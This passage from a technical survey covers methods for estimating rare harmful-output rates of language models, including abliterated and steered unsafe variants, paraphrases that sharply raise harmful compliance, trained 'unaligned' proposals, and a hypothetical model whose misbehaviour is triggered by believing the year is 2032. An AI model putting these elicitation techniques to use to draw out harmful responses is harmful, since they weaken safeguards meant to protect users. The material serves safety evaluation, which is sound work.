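QLD assumes that $a$ and $b$ are independent. Suppose the model outputs the target only when both take unusual values, each of which occurs in one prompt in 1,000. QLD will estimate a rate of about $10^{-6}$ even if those values never occur together and the true rate is zero. Whitening doesn't prevent this, since uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, a standard normal variable is uncorrelated with its own square.

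In Wu and Hilton's comparison, both importance samplers beat QLD. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* repeated the comparison on the same benchmark, and QLD did better on average at all three model sizes. The researchers had fixed a bug in the public QLD code and scored the raw estimates, without the correction that Wu and Hilton fitted to the true rates of other tokens. That correction had helped the importance samplers by replacing their many zero estimates with a reasonable guess.

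Testers can sometimes estimate a failure rate without any samples. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) describes how to calculate the cumulants of a network's activations (mean, variance, skew and so on) layer by layer from its weights. One test involved estimating the probability $\mu$ that a value in the network exceeds 3. When $\mu$ was below $1/n$, where $n$ is the number of samples, the calculation was more accurate than extrapolating from sampled cumulants, which was more accurate than fitting a normal distribution. Naive sampling was the least accurate method, worse than always answering zero. That makes sense if the measure is squared error, which averages about $\mu/n$ for naive sampling and is $\mu^2$ for an answer of zero. The networks in this test had random weights, so the result doesn't show that the calculation would work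 on a trained language model.

### Splitting in activation space

The study that rescored QLD also introduced gradient activation adaptive multilevel splitting (GA-AMLS), which applies splitting to activations. Splitting needs small random changes, which are more natural to make in activations than in text.

The method starts with 2,000 whitened activation vectors recorded from ordinary prompts. It scores each vector by the target token's logit minus the highest competing logit. At each threshold, it keeps the top 40% of the vectors, refills the set with copies, and moves each copy through 900 small random steps. Estimating a failure rate of $10^{-9}$ takes about 23 thresholds.

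The random steps have to preserve the reference distribution of activations, which has no known formula. GA-AMLS uses a simpler distribution instead, in which the whitened coordinates are independent and each follows a Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, a bell curve with heavier tails than the normal distribution. The method does find failures, but they are activation vectors, and there may be no prompt that produces them.

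The researchers tested how much the choice of tail matters, using 12 tokens from each of three prompt distributions. On the hexadecimal prompts, the share of estimates at least 1,000 times too low was:

| Assumed tail | Estimates at least 1,000 times too low |
|---|---|
| Student's t, 3 degrees of freedom | 0% |
| Student's t, 5 degrees of freedom (the default) | 8% |
| Student's t, 10 degrees of freedom | 50% |
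| Normal | 92% |

The choice made little difference on the other two. Twelve tokens is a small sample (one token is 8% of it), but the trend is too strong to be chance. A version with five degrees of freedom that let several coordinates take extreme values at once also removed the one bad estimate.

Repeating a run wouldn't reveal this kind of error, because a badly wrong estimate will usually be about equally wrong the next time. In a separate test with five runs per token, differences between runs accounted for at most 1.2% of the variation in the logarithm of the error, and differences between tokens accounted for almost all the rest.

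### Scoring an estimate of zero

To score estimates of zero without Wu and Hilton's correction, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* proposes the Shifted-Power Bregman loss:

$$L(\mu, \hat\mu) = \mu^{\alpha-2}\int_{\mu}^{\hat\mu} \frac{t-\mu}{(t+\varepsilon)^{\alpha}}\,dt.$$

The small constant $\varepsilon$ keeps the loss finite at zero, and $\alpha$ sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With $\varepsilon = 0$, setting $\alpha = 2$ gives the Itakura–Saito loss, and $\alpha = 1.5$ treats the two directions equally. At $\alpha = 1.5$, an estimate wrong by a factor of $m$ in either direction then has a loss of

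$$2\sqrt m + \frac{2}{\sqrt m} - 4,$$

which is about 3 for a factor of 10, 16 for a factor of 100 and 59 for a factor of 1,000. An optional extra factor of $\mu^{-\gamma}$ gives more weight to the rarest events.

The researchers scored all four methods with $\alpha = 1.5$ and $\varepsilon = 3.5 \times 10^{-12}$. These are the average losses over the eight prompt distributions:

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
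|---|---|---|---|
| ITGIS | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| MHIS | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| QLD | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| GA-AMLS | 17 | 51 | 28 |

The importance samplers' losses depend heavily on the penalty for an estimate of zero, which $\varepsilon$ determines. With this $\varepsilon$, that penalty is about 30 if the true rate is $10^{-9}$, 330 if it is $10^{-7}$ and 3,400 if it is $10^{-5}$. The size of their losses therefore has little meaning. The ranking of QLD and GA-AMLS barely depends on $\varepsilon$.

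GA-AMLS does better, but its estimates are still inaccurate. A method would have a loss of 17 if every estimate were wrong by a factor of about 110. In practice the errors vary widely, and a few very bad estimates account for much of the average loss. QLD tends to overestimate, especially for the rarest tokens. GA-AMLS has less bias but more scatter, and a few of its estimates are far too low.

With $\alpha = 2$, which penalises underestimates more, the ranking reverses. On the four-layer model, QLD's average loss is about 860, compared with about 4,500 for GA-AMLS. The researchers conclude that the choice of method should depend on which error is worse. An auditor who mainly fears missing a failure might prefer QLD, but its upward bias is a side effect of the independence assumption and is not guaranteed for other models.

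GA-AMLS has an advantage mainly on the rarest events. For tokens with a failure rate above about $5 \times 10^{-7}$, QLD did better on the two- and four-layer models even at $\alpha = 1.5$. GA-AMLS also takes 300 to 400 times as long as QLD and three to seven times as long as the importance samplers. All these tests used models with at most four layers.

### Forecasting the worst query

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated from one query to another, using larger models and responses that vary at random. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that a response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Testers can sometimes measure this probability even if the behaviour never appears in a normal test, by sampling many responses or multiplying token probabilities.

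Their forecast rests on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many distributions, the maximum of a large sample approaches one of three shapes, and Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores lead to the one called the Gumbel distribution. They justify this by an analogy with the scaling laws for training language models, so the main support has to come from tests. The method works as follows:

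1. Convert each elicitation probability $P$ into a score $\psi = -\ln(-\ln P)$, which spreads out the very small values.
2. Take the ten highest scores among the $m$ evaluation queries and estimate $S(\psi)$, the fraction of queries that score above each.
3. Fit the straight line $\ln S(\psi) = c\psi + d$.
4. Extend the line to the score that one query in $n$ exceeds, and convert it back to a probability:

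$$\psi_n = -\frac{\ln n + d}{c}, \qquad P_n = e^{-e^{-\psi_n}}.$$

(The published formula for $\psi_n$ has the wrong sign in front of the intercept.)

The straight line means that $-\ln P$ shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose it is 20 for the one-in-100 query and 10 for the one-in-1,000 query, or probabilities of $2 \times 10^{-9}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$. It should then be 5 for the one-in-10,000 query and 2.5 for the one-in-100,000 query, which gives a forecast probability of 8% for the last query. The forecast is quite sensitive to noise. If the second value had been 12 instead of 10, the forecast would have been 1.3%.

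Jones and colleagues tested this on four Claude models from 2024, with 100,000 generated queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. To save computation, they mostly measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. A simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores was off by 2.4. With 900 evaluation queries and 90,000 deployment queries, 86% of the forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth, compared with a reported 72% for the main experiment. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts as the average, the other 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average, so the method is usually useful but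 occasionally very wrong.

They also forecast the fraction of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds a threshold, such as 50%. This fraction is a failure rate if a query counts as a failure whenever it usually elicits the behaviour. The average error was about 0.8 orders of magnitude (a factor of six), compared with 3.3 to 4.0 orders for the normal fit. Averaging forecasts from many evaluation sets roughly halved the error in orders of magnitude, which suggests that much of the error came from which queries happened to be in each set.

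In a more realistic test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 responses per query and checked whether a key word appeared anywhere in them. The error in the worst-query forecast was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. This task was easier in one respect, because the highest probabilities were often large and couldn't rise much further. Repeated sampling takes a lot of compute, so they suggest importance sampling as a more efficient way to estimate each query's probability.

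*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* follows this suggestion. Its test generated 25 paraphrases of each of 309 queries and used 30% of the resulting queries for evaluation and 70% to stand in for deployment. The forecasts were reliable, but the deployment set was only 2.3 times as large as the evaluation set, so the result is weak evidence about forecasting over several orders of magnitude.

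### Extending a line from an unsafe model

Logit path extrapolation, published in May 2026, keeps the prompt fixed and extrapolates from one model to another. It needs a less safe variant of the model being tested. The developers used Qwen3 4B, a small open-weight model, and an "abliterated" copy, which lacks the internal direction associated with refusing requests.

At every token, the method mixes the two models' logits:

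$$z_\alpha = \alpha\, z_{\text{original}} + (1-\alpha)\, z_{\text{unsafe}}.$$

(This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the one in the loss.) The formula resembles the one in Goodfire's *model diff amplification*, which takes the difference between a model's logits before and after some training and amplifies it to bring out rare behaviours. Logit path extrapolation stays between the two models instead of going beyond them.

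The program starts at $\alpha = 0.95$ and moves towards the unsafe model in steps of 0.05, sampling ten responses at each step, until at least half comply with the harmful request. It then moves back towards the original model, sampling up to 100 responses per step, and stops when none comply. Finally, it fits a straight line to the logarithm of the compliance rate and extends the line to $\alpha = 1$.

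The line is nearly exact when compliance is rare and a single token decides whether the model complies or refuses. The gap between the logits of the two options is then the logarithm of the odds of complying, and it changes linearly with $\alpha$. Because compliance is rare, the odds and the probability are almost equal, so the logarithm of the probability is nearly linear too. This argument doesn't carry over directly to real responses, which contain many tokens and can comply in many ways. The developers describe the linear relation as empirical and say it may not hold in other settings.

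Logit path extrapolation was tested on harmful requests that Qwen3 4B never complied with in 100 tries. The task was to identify which of them the model complied with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method did this as well as naive sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses. It also beat importance sampling that used the abliterated model as the proposal.

This measures whether the method ranks prompts correctly, not whether its estimated rates are right, so multiplying every estimate by 100 wouldn't change the result. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to sorting prompts into two groups, and it may not hold for a tester who wants the failure rate to within a factor of two. The groups also depend on a very reliable judge. If the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, wrongly flagged one refusal in 100,000, about 63% of the prompts that never succeed would end up in the wrong group.

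The fitted line can also miss a second kind of failure. Suppose one kind of harmful response has probability 0.1 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and falls steadily to $10^{-6}$ at $\alpha = 1$, while another has probability $10^{-5}$ throughout. With 100 responses per step, the tester will almost certainly see only the first kind. The line will fit the data well but give an estimate of about $10^{-6}$, which is about one eleventh of the true rate.

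### A wrong curve and a missed region

Schwarzer and Niekum separate two extrapolation errors in the forecasts of Jones and colleagues. The first occurs when the curve bends beyond the data. The forecast is then too high if the tail thins out faster than the fitted line, and too low if the tail is heavier. The second occurs when the data leave out a rare, risky kind of input, which makes the forecast too low. Random variation in which queries are in the evaluation set also adds noise, which pushes the forecast upwards on average when the line is fitted to ten points. That may be why Jones and colleagues' forecasts for dangerous chemicals and biological agents were too low only 34% of the time.

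Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecasts on real user prompts, using those marked as toxic in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They measured the probability that the response begins with an offensive word. The forecasts underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 2,050, only about eight times as many, and the forecast was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low. Good results on generated queries may therefore not carry over to real ones.

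A tester may notice that a curve is wrong by fitting it to 100 queries, forecasting the highest score among 1,000, and comparing the forecast with the actual highest score. An error that grows with more data is another warning sign. When Jones and colleagues increased the evaluation set from 100 to 1,000 queries, the normal fit's error in forecasting how many queries exceed a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude.

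These checks can't reveal a kind of query that is missing from the evaluation set. If one query in 50,000 belongs to a kind that always elicits the failure, an evaluation set of 1,000 has a 98% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 will contain about two. The other queries can lie on a perfectly straight line, and extrapolating from them can give a highest elicitation probability of 8% when it is really 100%. Activation methods have the same weakness. Hilton's hypothetical model that misbehaves once it concludes that the year is 2032 might show nothing unusual in its activations on ordinary prompts, which would leave QLD and GA-AMLS with nothing to extrapolate from.

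Schwarzer and Niekum argue that no forecasting method can solve this if the common inputs carry little information about the rare ones. They propose instead training the model so that its risk scores follow the line. They tested this in a game where a language model guards a password, and in a simulated maze with rare traps. It reduced the squared error of the forecast on new cases by factors of 14 to 60. The training set must be large enough to contain the rare inputs, but the evaluation set used afterwards does not have to be.

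## Reweighting a model's responses to a fixed prompt, 2026

Wu and Hilton had to use artificial prompts, but a tester with access to a model's token probabilities can apply importance sampling to its real responses. In 2026 several groups did this with a fixed prompt. This method allows failure to be defined as a property of the whole response, such as harmful advice. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* points out that failure in the earlier work depended only on which single token the model ranked first.

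Let $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ be a response of $T$ tokens to a fixed prompt $c$. Its probability and its importance weight are both products:

$$p(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}), \qquad w(y) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})},$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. Any model that uses the same tokens can serve as the proposal $q$, as long as it gives some probability to every failure.

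Small differences multiply across the tokens of a response, as they do across Feng and colleagues' driving decisions. If the proposal makes each of 100 tokens 10% less likely than the original model does, the response has a weight of about 38,000.

### Umbrella sampling on text

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, by physicists at the University of Nottingham, applies umbrella sampling to text with very few changes. A response takes the place of a molecule, and a score $s(y)$ takes the place of the reaction coordinate. The biased distributions are

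$$p_\lambda(y) = \frac{p(y)\,e^{\lambda s(y)}}{Z(\lambda)}.$$

A positive $\lambda$ favours high scores, a negative one favours low scores, and $\lambda = 0$ gives the original model. (The paper uses the opposite sign for $\lambda$.) Each value of $\lambda$ acts as one window. MBAR estimates the unknown constants $Z(\lambda)$ and combines the windows.

Nobody can sample from $p_\lambda$ one token at a time, since the score depends on the finished text. The physicists used transition path sampling, a form of the Metropolis algorithm that chemists developed for studying how a system moves from one state to another:

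1. Start with a response from the original model.
2. Pick a random position, delete everything after it, and have the original model write a new ending.
3. Compute the new score $s'$. Keep the new response with probability $\min(1, e^{\lambda(s'-s)})$, and otherwise count the old one again.
4. Repeat many times, then move to a slightly stronger bias and continue from the current response.

The acceptance rule contains no token probabilities because the model draws each new ending with its probability under $p$, so $p$ cancels and only the change in score remains. (If responses can differ in length, the rule also multiplies the exponential by the old length divided by the new one.) $p$ cancels from MBAR's weights too. A tester can therefore apply the method to a model that returns only text, provided the model can continue a partial response and the score doesn't depend on the token probabilities.

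The physicists tested this on TinyStories-8M, a model with 8 million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They gave it the start of a story about a rhinoceros and had it write 100 tokens. One score was the logarithm of the response's probability. The other was the automated readability index,

$$4.71\,\frac{\text{characters}}{\text{words}} + 0.5\,\frac{\text{words}}{\text{sentences}} - 21.43,$$

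which estimates the reading age that a text requires. An index of 1 suits a child of five or six and an index of 14 a university student, so a high index counts as a failure for a model that writes for children.

For each score, they ran chains through ten increasingly strong biases in each direction, generating about 8 million responses. Each step rewrites half the response on average, so this took about 400 million tokens. They compared the result with 4.2 million responses sampled directly from the model, which took about as many tokens. A single response among 4.2 million represents a probability of $2.4 \times 10^{-7}$, so direct sampling gives little information about anything rarer. Umbrella sampling reached probability densities several orders of magnitude lower, and gave estimates for readability scores well beyond those in the training data. On four further prompts, it extended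 all but one of the tails further than direct sampling did.

These tail estimates have no independent benchmark, so their support comes from internal checks:

- The Gelman–Rubin statistic compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. The physicists discarded any bias where it was 1.1 or more, along with the first 10% of every run.
- They measured the overlap between neighbouring biases, using 0.03 as the minimum, and found it sufficient.
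- They resampled whole chains 100 times to get confidence intervals. In the tails, the intervals were much narrower relative to the estimates than those from direct sampling.
- They compared the full runs with the first half of each. Some tail estimates changed by nearly their own size when the number of steps doubled.

The last check suggests that the tail estimates have roughly the right order of magnitude but aren't precise. The changes were often about as large as the confidence intervals, so the physicists recommend running each chain longer before adding more chains.

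Chains with a strong bias towards hard-to-read text often got stuck in repetition. One response repeats the syllable "ru" more than 50 times, which the index counts as a very long word. The model gives such text a surprisingly high probability, even though no children's story contains it. Once a chain reaches such text, almost any new ending scores lower, so the chain rarely moves away from it. The sampling method makes this worse because it seldom changes the beginning of a response. To change the first few tokens, it must cut near the start, which discards nearly all the text that produced the high score.

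Most safety failures also lack a graded score to guide the chain. The physicists suggest biasing the chain towards a smoother stand-in, such as the number of suspicious words, and using the judge only for the final estimate.

### A steered model as the proposal

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, by researchers at New York University and Columbia, avoids Markov chains by sampling from a less safe version of the same model. The researchers create this version with activation steering, adjusting the model's internal activations while it runs so that it refuses less often. Every draw is independent, and the tester can compute both $p(y)$ and $q(y)$, so the ordinary unbiased estimator applies.

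A strongly steered model produces many hits, but they may be responses that the original model would almost never write. The researchers therefore use two methods to keep the proposal close to the original. One mixes the two models at every token, with a share $\alpha$ for the original:

$$q(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}}(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}) + \alpha\,p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t}).$$

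The other approach switches back to the original model after a set number of tokens. From then on $p$ and $q$ are equal, so the later tokens don't affect the weight. This should work well when the first few words determine whether the model refuses.

To choose the strength of the steering, the share $\alpha$ and the switching point, they use the cross-entropy method that O'Kelly and colleagues had used for driving. They generate responses with randomly chosen settings, written $q_{\text{rand}}$, and pick the settings $\phi$ that maximise

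$$\sum_i \frac{p(y_i)}{q_{\text{rand}}(y_i)}\, f(y_i)\, \ln q_\phi(y_i).$$

Only harmful responses count in this sum, each in proportion to how common it is under the original model. The researchers used the same responses to evaluate every combination of settings. They did this on 10% of their test queries, then used the winning proposal for all of them. For each of the five models they tested, it gave a lower squared error than proposals with other steering strengths. But a kind of harmful response that never appears during selection cannot influence the choice.

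### What mixing guarantees

Mixing two models can put a strict limit on the weights, but the limit depends on whether the mixing happens once per response or at every token. Choosing a model at random before the first token and letting it write the whole text gives a defensive mixture, the precaution that Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, proposed. Then $q(y) = (1-\alpha)\,q_{\text{steered}}(y) + \alpha\,p(y)$, which is at least $\alpha\,p(y)$, so

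$$w(y) \le \frac{1}{\alpha}.$$

With token-level mixing, the same argument applies separately to each token. Each ratio is at most $1/\alpha$, and the weight is the product of $T$ of them:

$$w(y) \le \alpha^{-T}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$ and 100 tokens, the first bound is 10 and the second is $10^{100}$. As the researchers note, token-level mixing keeps the forward KL divergence from $p$ to $q$ finite, but the divergence can still be as large as $T\ln(1/\alpha)$, or about 230 in this example. Switching back to the original model lowers the second bound because $T$ then counts only the tokens before the switch. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a switch after five tokens, no weight can exceed 32.

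Actual weights are usually far below the token-level bound, but they can still be large. Suppose steering halves the probability of each token in a 20-token harmful response. Without mixing, the response's weight is about a million. Token-level mixing with $\alpha = 0.1$ reduces this to about 156,000, and whole-response mixing to 10.

Token-level mixing does better when the steered model makes only one token of a harmful response less likely. Suppose steering makes the first token 1,000 times less likely and each of the next ten twice as likely. With whole-response mixing, the response is about as common as under the original model. Token-level mixing makes it about 60 times more common, because the original model can supply the first token and the steered model the rest. Whole-response mixing protects against the worst case, but token-level mixing may find more harmful responses in a typical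 case. A tester could get both benefits by using the token-level proposal as one component of a whole-response mixture.

### Harmful requests

The main test used 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, from the public benchmark StrongREJECT. A fine-tuned language model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The researchers first sampled 10,000 responses to every request from each of five models. They also collected one greedy response, in which the model always picks its most likely next token.

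| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy response | Requests with at least one harmful response in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second column of percentages is sensitive to the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly flagged one refusal in 10,000, about 63% of requests would get a hit from false alarms alone. The Olmo result suggests that false alarms are rarer than that. If their rate is the same for every request, it can't be much above one in 50,000 on Olmo's responses. A similar rate on Llama-3.1-8B's responses would explain only a small part of its 74%.

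The researchers drew 1,000 responses per request from the chosen proposal, and most of the resulting importance sampling estimates agreed well with those from the 10,000 direct samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports that importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling, and gives the example of estimating a probability of about $10^{-4}$ from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples have only a 5% chance of containing a hit.

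However, the benchmark is imprecise at such low rates. A request with a failure rate of $10^{-4}$ produces one failure in 10,000 samples on average, so its measured rate has a relative error of about 100%. Even ten failures, a measured rate of $10^{-3}$, are consistent with true rates from about $4.8 \times 10^{-4}$ to $1.8 \times 10^{-3}$.

The comparison also left out every request with no hits among the 10,000 samples, which removed about a quarter of the requests for Llama-3.1-8B and more than four fifths for Olmo. Some requests with very low rates remained by chance. A request with a true rate of $10^{-5}$ has about a 10% chance of producing a hit, and if it does, its measured rate is at least ten times too high, so a correct importance-sampling estimate looks too low. The test therefore provides good evidence about the estimates for failure rates of about $10^{-3}$ and above, but little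 evidence about those for rates far below $10^{-4}$.

The researchers also tested the method on sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and making up facts, two failures that can occur on harmless requests. With 20 leading questions for each, importance sampling was at least as accurate as naive sampling at every sample size, on both models. The advantage was larger for sycophancy, which was much rarer.

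### Small changes of wording

Each estimate applies to one exact prompt, and the same request in other words can have a very different failure rate. The researchers had the language model Grok 3 write 25 paraphrases of each request, without trying to make them more effective. (It refused four requests, leaving 309.) They then estimated the failure rate of every paraphrase. For a request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimates for the original wording and for the most harmful paraphrase were:

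| Model | Original wording | Most harmful paraphrase |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | $9.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0.28 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | $2.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | 0.45 |

The highest of 25 estimates is likely to be too high. The researchers checked for this by sampling 100 fresh responses from the original models for each of 100 requests. With the worst paraphrase, the share of requests that produced at least one harmful response rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. So wording has a large effect, at least on whether a harmful response appears in 100 tries.

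The very low estimates have much less support. For a request about belittling someone because of their gender, the estimate for Phi-4 was $5.0 \times 10^{-12}$ with the original wording and $1.5 \times 10^{-3}$ with the worst paraphrase, a ratio of 300 million. Ten thousand samples without a hit only show that a rate is probably below $3 \times 10^{-4}$, nearly eight orders of magnitude above the estimate for the original wording.

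An estimate that low means all the harmful responses drawn from the proposal had tiny weights, so the original model would almost never write them. The original model may still have a more likely way to fail. Suppose Phi-4 also gives some other harmful response with probability $10^{-5}$, but the steered model rarely does. Then 10,000 direct samples would miss it 90% of the time, and importance sampling would usually miss it too. As in the $|x|$ example, the estimator would still be unbiased, but a single run would probably give a number millions of times too small. The estimate of exactly zero for Qwen2.5-7B on the same request simply means that the proposal produced no harmful responses.

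The method also needs access to the model's internals, and longer outputs make it harder to use. For a reasoning model, the weight has to include every token of the chain of thought, even if the judge reads only the answer. In a conversation, the weight is a product over all the model's turns. The user's turns cancel if the same simulated user writes them under both normal and biased sampling. The researchers worked out formulas for both settings but didn't test them.

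### Training a proposal without examples of failure

Yang and colleagues object that steering needs examples of the failure, both to find the steering direction and to choose the settings. Collecting examples of a very rare failure is itself a rare-event problem. Their method, Iterative Unalignment, published in September 2026, trains a copy of the model to be the proposal without needing any initial examples of the failure. A single change to the model's parameters affects the next-token probabilities at every position, so the search can use ordinary gradient-based training.

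The training separates two things that classical methods often combine. The judge $f$ decides whether a response is a failure, and a smooth surrogate $S$ tells the training which way to go. If the failure is that a certain word appears, for instance, the surrogate is the average log probability of that word at each position, which the program can calculate even when the word never appears. Each round works as follows:

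1. Draw a batch of responses from the current proposal.
2. Adjust the proposal's parameters to increase the batch average of $S(y) - \lambda R(y)$, where $R(y)$ adds up the reverse KL divergence from the original model's next-token probabilities at every position.
3. Measure the effective sample size as a share of the batch. If it is below a target, increase $\lambda$ to hold the proposal closer to the original model, and if it is above, reduce $\lambda$.

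The third step uses all the responses and a target of 0.5% until 10% of the batch are hits. After that it uses only the hits, with a target of 10%, so that 100 hits are worth about ten equally weighted ones. When training ends, the tester draws fresh responses from the final proposal and applies the ordinary estimator. Yang and colleagues found that when a fixed $\lambda$ was too small, the proposal concentrated on a few easy ways to fail and the estimates were far too low, and that when it was too large, many batches contained no hits.

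A surrogate can be broader than the failure. For example, if the failure is an agent gaining elevated permissions and then deleting important data, a surrogate that rewards any delete command will also produce harmless attempts. These waste samples, but the judge scores them zero. A surrogate that is too narrow does more damage because it steers training away from some real failures and gives them enormous weights.

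### Reference rates down to one in a billion

Yang and colleagues chose failures whose true rates they could measure accurately. In most of the tests, the failure was that a chosen token $v$ appeared somewhere in the response. Instead of waiting for the token to appear, they added up its probability at every position before its first appearance:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} p(v \mid c, y_{<t})\;\mathbf{1}[v \text{ is not in } y_{<t}].$$

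The average of this sum over ordinary responses is exactly the failure rate, and every response contributes a positive amount. The sum also covers every token in the vocabulary at once. About a million responses were enough to measure a rate of $1.1 \times 10^{-9}$ to within 1.3%, whereas counting appearances to within 10% would have taken about $10^{11}$ responses. The method works only because the event depends on single tokens, so it can't replace importance sampling for failures that need a judge to read the whole response.

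The tests covered 319 combinations of model, response length and event, using GPT-2 Small (120 million parameters) and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion). The table shows the number of draws needed on GPT-2 for 95% of estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the truth, averaged over ten tokens with rates between $10^{-8}$ and $10^{-7}$.

| Response length | Naive sampling | Iterative Unalignment | Time saved, including training |
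|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 87 million | 349 | 1,750-fold |
| 30 tokens | 77 million | 255 | 1,660-fold |
| 50 tokens | 92 million | 1,103 | 949-fold |

For the 50-token responses, importance sampling takes about 37 minutes on one graphics processor instead of 25 days. For Gemma-2's 10-token responses, it needed 1,445 draws, compared with 135 million for naive sampling. With 128 draws after training, estimates for GPT-2 of events rarer than $10^{-7}$ were within a factor of about 15 of the true value in 95% of runs. These are the rarest failures for which anyone has checked importance sampling on whole responses against accurate reference values.

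Training takes 38,400 responses for each event, so the method saves time only for rare ones. For 10-token responses from GPT-2, training takes about as long as 46,000 naive draws. At a failure rate of $\mu$, naive sampling needs about $3/\mu$ draws to meet the factor-of-ten standard, because an estimate of zero counts as infinitely wrong. The method therefore breaks even at a failure rate of about one in 15,000. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) avoids training by sampling only from the original model and shifting effort towards partial responses that look likely to end in the failure.

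The gains were smaller for more complicated events. When a 10-token response had to contain "the", "was" and "connect" in that order, which happens about once in 800,000 responses, the method was 35 times faster than naive sampling. When any order was allowed, it was only 11 times faster, although that event is about three times as common. In that case, the proposal has to cover every order in the right proportions.

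The test closest to a real safety failure used a simple classifier that scores text for profanity. For GPT-2, the event had a rate of about $9 \times 10^{-5}$, with 15% uncertainty in that reference value. The method needed 64 draws where naive sampling needed about 35,000, but training took longer than those 35,000 draws would have. So the very large reductions in draws come from single-token events with an almost ideal surrogate, and nobody has shown similar reductions for harmful advice or database deletion.

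Yang and colleagues also trained proposals that could change less of the model. One version added a single trained vector to the activations, as in steering, and another added one to the logits. Both lost more of their advantage as the required accuracy increased. This suggests that changing the parameters gives better control over the importance weights, but it doesn't directly test the steered proposals used for harmful requests, which had different settings and a different selection method.

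They tested the Nottingham physicists' method directly on five single-token events. They used the target token's average log probability as the score and gave the method 38% more computing time than Iterative Unalignment needed to train and make 128 draws.

| True rate | Umbrella sampling | Iterative Unalignment |
|---|---|---|
| $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.0 \times 10^{-4}$ | $6.2 \times 10^{-4}$ |
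| $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $7.4 \times 10^{-6}$ | $7.5 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.8 \times 10^{-6}$ | 0 | $2.4 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| $1.2 \times 10^{-7}$ | 0 | $9.4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| $1.4 \times 10^{-8}$ | 0 | $1.3 \times 10^{-8}$ |

The chains passed the Gelman–Rubin check even when they found no failures. The check tests whether chains agree with one another, so it can't detect that all of them have stayed among ordinary responses and missed the event. Yang and colleagues used the same range of biases for every event, and these biases were too weak to make much difference, raising the hit rate only 1.7-fold for the most common event and about sixfold for the next most common. Stronger biases might have reached rarer events, but the chains could also have got stuck, as the readability chains did.

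## Reaching rare responses in stages, 2024 to 2026

A tester can also intervene while the model is still writing. The tester generates many partial responses in parallel, copies those that seem likely to end in failure, drops some of the others, and corrects the estimate for each intervention. This method applies splitting to partial text. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applied splitting to activations, and *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) applies it to events of increasing severity. With a steered or trained proposal, by contrast, the tester chooses the bias before a response begins, and the judge sees only the finished response.

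### Twisted sequential Monte Carlo

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) is a family of methods that build up a population of samples step by step, copying and discarding members along the way. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, brought a "twisted" version to language models. The twist is a function $\psi_t(y_{1:t})$ that scores a partial response by its prospects. Ideally, it equals the probability that the response will end in the failure:

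$$\psi_t^*(y_{1:t}) = \sum_{y_{t+1:T}} p(y_{t+1:T} \mid c, y_{1:t})\, f(y) = \sum_{v} p(v \mid c, y_{1:t})\,\psi_{t+1}^*(y_{1:t}, v).$$

The right-hand side says that the chance of failure now is the average of the chances after each possible next token $v$. Given any twist, ideal or not, the method works as follows:

1. Extend each of $N$ partial responses by one token drawn from a proposal $q$, which can be the original model.
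2. Give each one the weight

$$w_t = \frac{p(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})}{q(y_t \mid c, y_{<t})}\;\frac{\psi_t(y_{1:t})}{\psi_{t-1}(y_{1:t-1})},$$

with $\psi_0 = 1$. At the last token, the judge's verdict $f(y)$ replaces $\psi_T$.

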